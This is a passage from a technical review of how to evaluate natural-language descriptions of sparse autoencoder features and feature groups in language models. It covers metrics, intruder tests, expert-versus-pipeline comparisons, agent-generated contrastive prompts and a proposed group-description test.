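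Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced randomness into the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B but kept the decoder directions close to random starting values. The average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. However, the decoder could still learn under this restriction. Each direction needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can have a component of up to 0.6 in a perpendicular direction. Two unrelated directions in a 2,304-dimensional space usually have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large enough to capture something learned. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also free to learn.

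When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so description scores can detect a truly random SAE. They tested only single features, but this kind of SAE would also be a useful control for families, because any method that finds many well-described families in it must be getting them from the text or the describing model.

### Metrics that miss a wrong description

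Some metrics give a description that is too broad or too narrow the same score as a correct one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. The description "animal" is too broad, but it has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron. "Dog" is too narrow, but it has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Only a metric that penalizes both kinds of error will score the correct description, "pet", above the other two.

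Two tests check whether a metric penalizes descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The Missing Labels Test imitates a description that is too narrow by randomly deleting half of the correct labels for a concept. The Extra Labels Test imitates one that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of texts in both sets by the number in either. Recall and AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two classes, failed. Pearson correlation also failed when researchers calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

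Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts. A narrow description fits 50 of those 100 texts and no others. A broad description fits all 100, plus another 100 that don't activate the feature.

| Metric on all 10,000 texts | Correct description | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
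| Average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A balanced detection test estimates the measure in the fourth row, which hardly penalises the broad description. For a judge that only answers yes or no, this measure is also the AUC. F1 has the same weakness when the test is balanced, as on the food website. With 100 activating texts and 100 random others, the broad description would have an F1 of 0.995. The good result for F1 therefore doesn't show that the family scores in the arXiv study avoid this weakness, because the study's mix of test abstracts is unknown.

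*Language models can explain neurons in language models* scored descriptions on top-activating and random text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared this method with scoring on random text alone. Scores on random text were significantly lower, although SAE features still beat the baselines. Both main studies of group descriptions tested them on strongly activating texts, which may have made their scores too high as well.

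Nobody seems to have published a version of either of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests for groups of features, but both would be easy to adapt. For the family of bread, cake and pastry features, researchers could score the descriptions "bread and cakes" and "bread, cakes, pastry and soup". If neither scores clearly below "bread, cakes and pastry", the scoring method can't detect a missing child feature or an unwanted topic.

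### Leaving the description out

In the intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, a judge picks the odd one out of five texts. The test doesn't depend on the wording of a description. The four activating texts in each question come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The fifth text, the intruder, activates other features, and the researchers mark some of its tokens at random so that the judge can't identify it by a lack of marks.

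Human accuracy averaged 65% but varied widely across the 56 features. It was above 80% on a third of them and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated well with the human scores (Spearman 0.85). On a smaller set of 40 features, the correlation was 0.87 between two people, and 0.86 and 0.69 between Claude and each of them. The 0.85 is higher than the 0.59 to 0.69 for description scores, but the two results aren't quite comparable because here the people and the model did the same task. The human raters were also the researchers themselves, and each feature in the smaller set had only three to five questions.

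In another version, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the feature's activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating text among four of the strongest 51% of the time, so the strongest texts often don't resemble the rest. Accuracy on the reverse task, finding a strongly activating text among weak ones, was only about 13%, below chance. These results are another reason for group tests to sample the whole range.

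An intruder test for groups could take one text from each of four children and add a text that activates no member. If the children have nothing in common, the judge should be right only about 20% of the time. This would identify groups that can only be described with a list, such as "pulsars, dark matter and solar flares". Researchers could also take four texts from one child and an intruder from another. A score near 20% would mean that the two children are nearly interchangeable, so one description for both would lose very little. None of the group studies includes either version.

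### Experts who score worse than the pipeline

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared descriptions by human experts, an AI agent and EleutherAI's standard pipeline. They had first manually checked the pipeline's descriptions of 50 features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, and 19 of the descriptions (38%) failed at least one criterion. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described a feature's input when its effect on the next token explains the feature better.

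They then built an agent that could test its ideas on new prompts and change the feature's activation, and asked interpretability researchers to write descriptions using similar tools. The results cover 27 features:

| Written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

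The post's summary gives the scores as 58%, 82% and 84%, but these figures mix two measures. The 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two are averages over all three tests. The experts' average over all three tests was 68%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well any description can score. If a feature has no neat meaning, no short description can predict it well. This would explain why the agent's extra tools didn't help, and why its scores correlated with the pipeline's across features (r = 0.81). The best score from any method also fell from 92% for features that respond mostly to one token to 77% for those with the most varied tokens, though each category has only five features.

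Alternatively, the score may favour the kind of text that machines write. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions for both automated methods and judged all the descriptions. For one feature, the pipeline's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but their more complete description scored 59%. Both descriptions fit every text with "so far", and the extra phrases are too rare in random text to cause many wrong acceptances, so the judge most likely failed to apply the longer description properly.

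This second reading explains the experts' results much better. A ceiling on the best possible score can't explain why experts scored more than 20 points below a machine on the same features. The machines don't seem to have reached a ceiling either, because a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both of them. On the embedding test, which compares the description with the texts numerically and doesn't need a judge to apply it, the experts were less than two points behind. Some of the gap, though, arises because experts made claims that the test doesn't measure. For example, one expert described a feature as anticipating words related to applications, which is a claim about the model's output that detection doesn't test.

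The experiment can't show whether the judge rates its own descriptions higher because it wrote them or because they are short. Using a different judge, or having someone shorten the experts' descriptions, would help separate these explanations. Using one model to both write and judge descriptions remains common. Karvonen and colleagues do so in SAEBench, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) adopts the same score, and in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) GPT-4o-mini writes each description and then tests it on ten active and ten silent texts. Comparisons between two networks can still be valid, since any bias affects both, but the scores themselves are harder to trust.

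The problem is probably worse for groups, because an accurate description of a family often needs qualifications. If the judge handles qualifications badly, researchers who choose the highest-scoring description will get one that is short and too broad. There is very little evidence on human-written group descriptions. Arora and colleagues compared them with machine-written ones for only eight groups, and Patel and colleagues replaced the human labels with machine-written descriptions before testing.

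### Prompts designed to prove a description wrong

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent system called InterpAgent that looks for texts that fit a description but fail to activate the feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't. It runs them all through the model, calculates seven scores, and revises the description based on the weakest ones. It can repeat this up to four times.

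One feature in a Gemma 2 SAE shows how this exposes a condition missing from a description. The original description was about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French in texts on these subjects. The original description had a detection F1 of 0.89, even though it also fits a great deal of English text that doesn't activate the feature. The new prompts that should have activated the feature under this description did so no more than the other new prompts. For the best revised description, the difference between the two sets of prompts was 2.5 standard deviations.

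Even this test is noisy. Another revised description named informal French and technology in almost the same words, but its prompts gave a difference of −0.7 standard deviations. With only 24 prompts, a description's score can depend heavily on which prompts the agent happens to write.

A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear, because each original description was ranked against four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. But the revisions often resemble one another, so an equally good original would rank first more than 20% of the time, and the stronger models may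 still have produced some real improvement. Comparing the original directly with the final revision on the same new prompts would settle whether revision helps.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also wrote contrasting prompts. It found that one feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The agent's average score was still no higher than the pipeline's, which would be expected if random negatives rarely include the texts that an overly broad description gets wrong.

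The same approach would work well for groups, although neither study tried it. Given the description "recipes", an agent could write recipes for soup, salad and bread, then check whether any feature in the group is active on each. If the soup and salad recipes activated none of them, those recipes would become hard negatives. InterpAgent also reports when several quite different descriptions fit a feature about equally well. For a group, that would suggest that the features don't belong together.

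### Whether selection scores predict effects

Researchers who want to intervene on a model often choose features using scores that measure how closely each feature's activations follow some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) showed in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores can be a poor guide to what an intervention will do. These selection scores differ from description scores, but both rely on activations observed on ordinary text.

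Suppose two activation values are always equal on natural prompts, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More generally, if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, no amount of data from those prompts can determine its effect.

Guo and colleagues propose calculating the effect from gradients instead. If $F(H)$ is the model's output for activations $H$, and $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes, the approximate average effect is

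$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)].$$

They tested this on SAEs for four models, with tasks such as naming the language people speak in a given country. When ablating a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear prediction from the feature's activation was right in only 17–35%. The linear prediction used only the final token, where many of the features were never active, and they counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The low figures therefore don't mean that the linear prediction usually gave the wrong direction.

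Selection scores can also rank features badly. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task and ablated them as a group on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradients had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task. The sets had no descriptions, so the result doesn't show that anyone could predict the effect from a label.

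It does give a good reason not to infer a family's effect from co-activation or from a high prediction score. The formula also offers a cheap check on each member. Because $\alpha$ is linear in the change, the estimated effect of ablating a whole group is the sum of the estimates for its members:

$$\alpha(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_m) = \alpha(\Delta_1) + \dots + \alpha(\Delta_m).$$

Researchers could therefore see whether all or only a few of the features in a "Texas" group contribute to the answer "Austin". The estimate becomes unreliable for large changes, so they would still need to run the intervention itself, with matched random features as a control, as Birardi and Paulo did.

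### A better test for group descriptions

A test that meets these objections can keep the basic detection task, but it needs different texts, different comparison groups and a different judge.

To measure the coverage $c_i$ of each child, researchers draw 50 texts from its whole range of activation strengths, leaving out any text that a model read while grouping or describing the features. The judge reads one text at a time and doesn't know how many should fit the description. The researchers report the coverage of every child. With 50 texts, a coverage of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to reveal a child that the description misses.

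**Random and hard negatives.** The judge also reads 1,000 random texts and 100 hard negatives, none of which activates any member. An agent can write the hard negatives, or researchers can search for them in ordinary text. They need to decide beforehand whether the parent counts as a member, and to use the same negatives for every description they compare. If $b$ is the share of ordinary texts that activate the group, $C$ is the pooled coverage and $f$ is the share of random negatives that the judge accepts, precision on ordinary text is

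$$P = \frac{bC}{bC + (1-b)f}.$$

Estimating precision takes many random negatives, because even a low false acceptance rate can lower precision substantially when a group is rarely active. For a group active on 3% of texts, with a coverage of 0.9, a false acceptance rate of 1% lowers precision to 0.74. A judge that makes no mistakes on 300 random negatives could still have a rate that high. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000, precision is probably at least 0.90.

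**Random groups of equal size.** For each real group, researchers draw the same number of features at random from the same SAE, matched to the real members in how often they activate and how well their own descriptions score. The same model then describes the random group under the same word limit. The limit makes it harder for a description to score well by listing unrelated topics. Patel and colleagues used random groups in their matching tests, but they drew the wrong options only from the same graph. The comparison proposed here would show how much better a real group's description scores than a random group's on ordinary text.

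The model that judges a description should be different from the one that wrote it, and should preferably come from another developer. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions. The judge should also score a reworded version of each description, because a large change in the score would mean that the score depends too much on wording.

The earlier food website example illustrates possible results. A new candidate description, "baking", fits all 1,000 activating texts and 1,500 others. The hard negatives are soup recipes.

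| Description | Coverage of bread | Coverage of cakes | Coverage of pastry | Random negatives accepted | Soup recipes accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recipes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44% | 100% | 0.20 |
| "Bread" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| "Baking" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 0% | 0.40 |

The separate columns show what is wrong with "recipes" and "bread", which a single F1 value would not. "Baking" is the best of the three descriptions of the whole family, but it would still be a poor predictor of when the family is active.

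This test is cheap to run. A family with six children needs 1,400 judgements. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, judging 100 such families and 100 random groups would cost about $8, although longer texts, a more expensive judge and the human checks would add to that.
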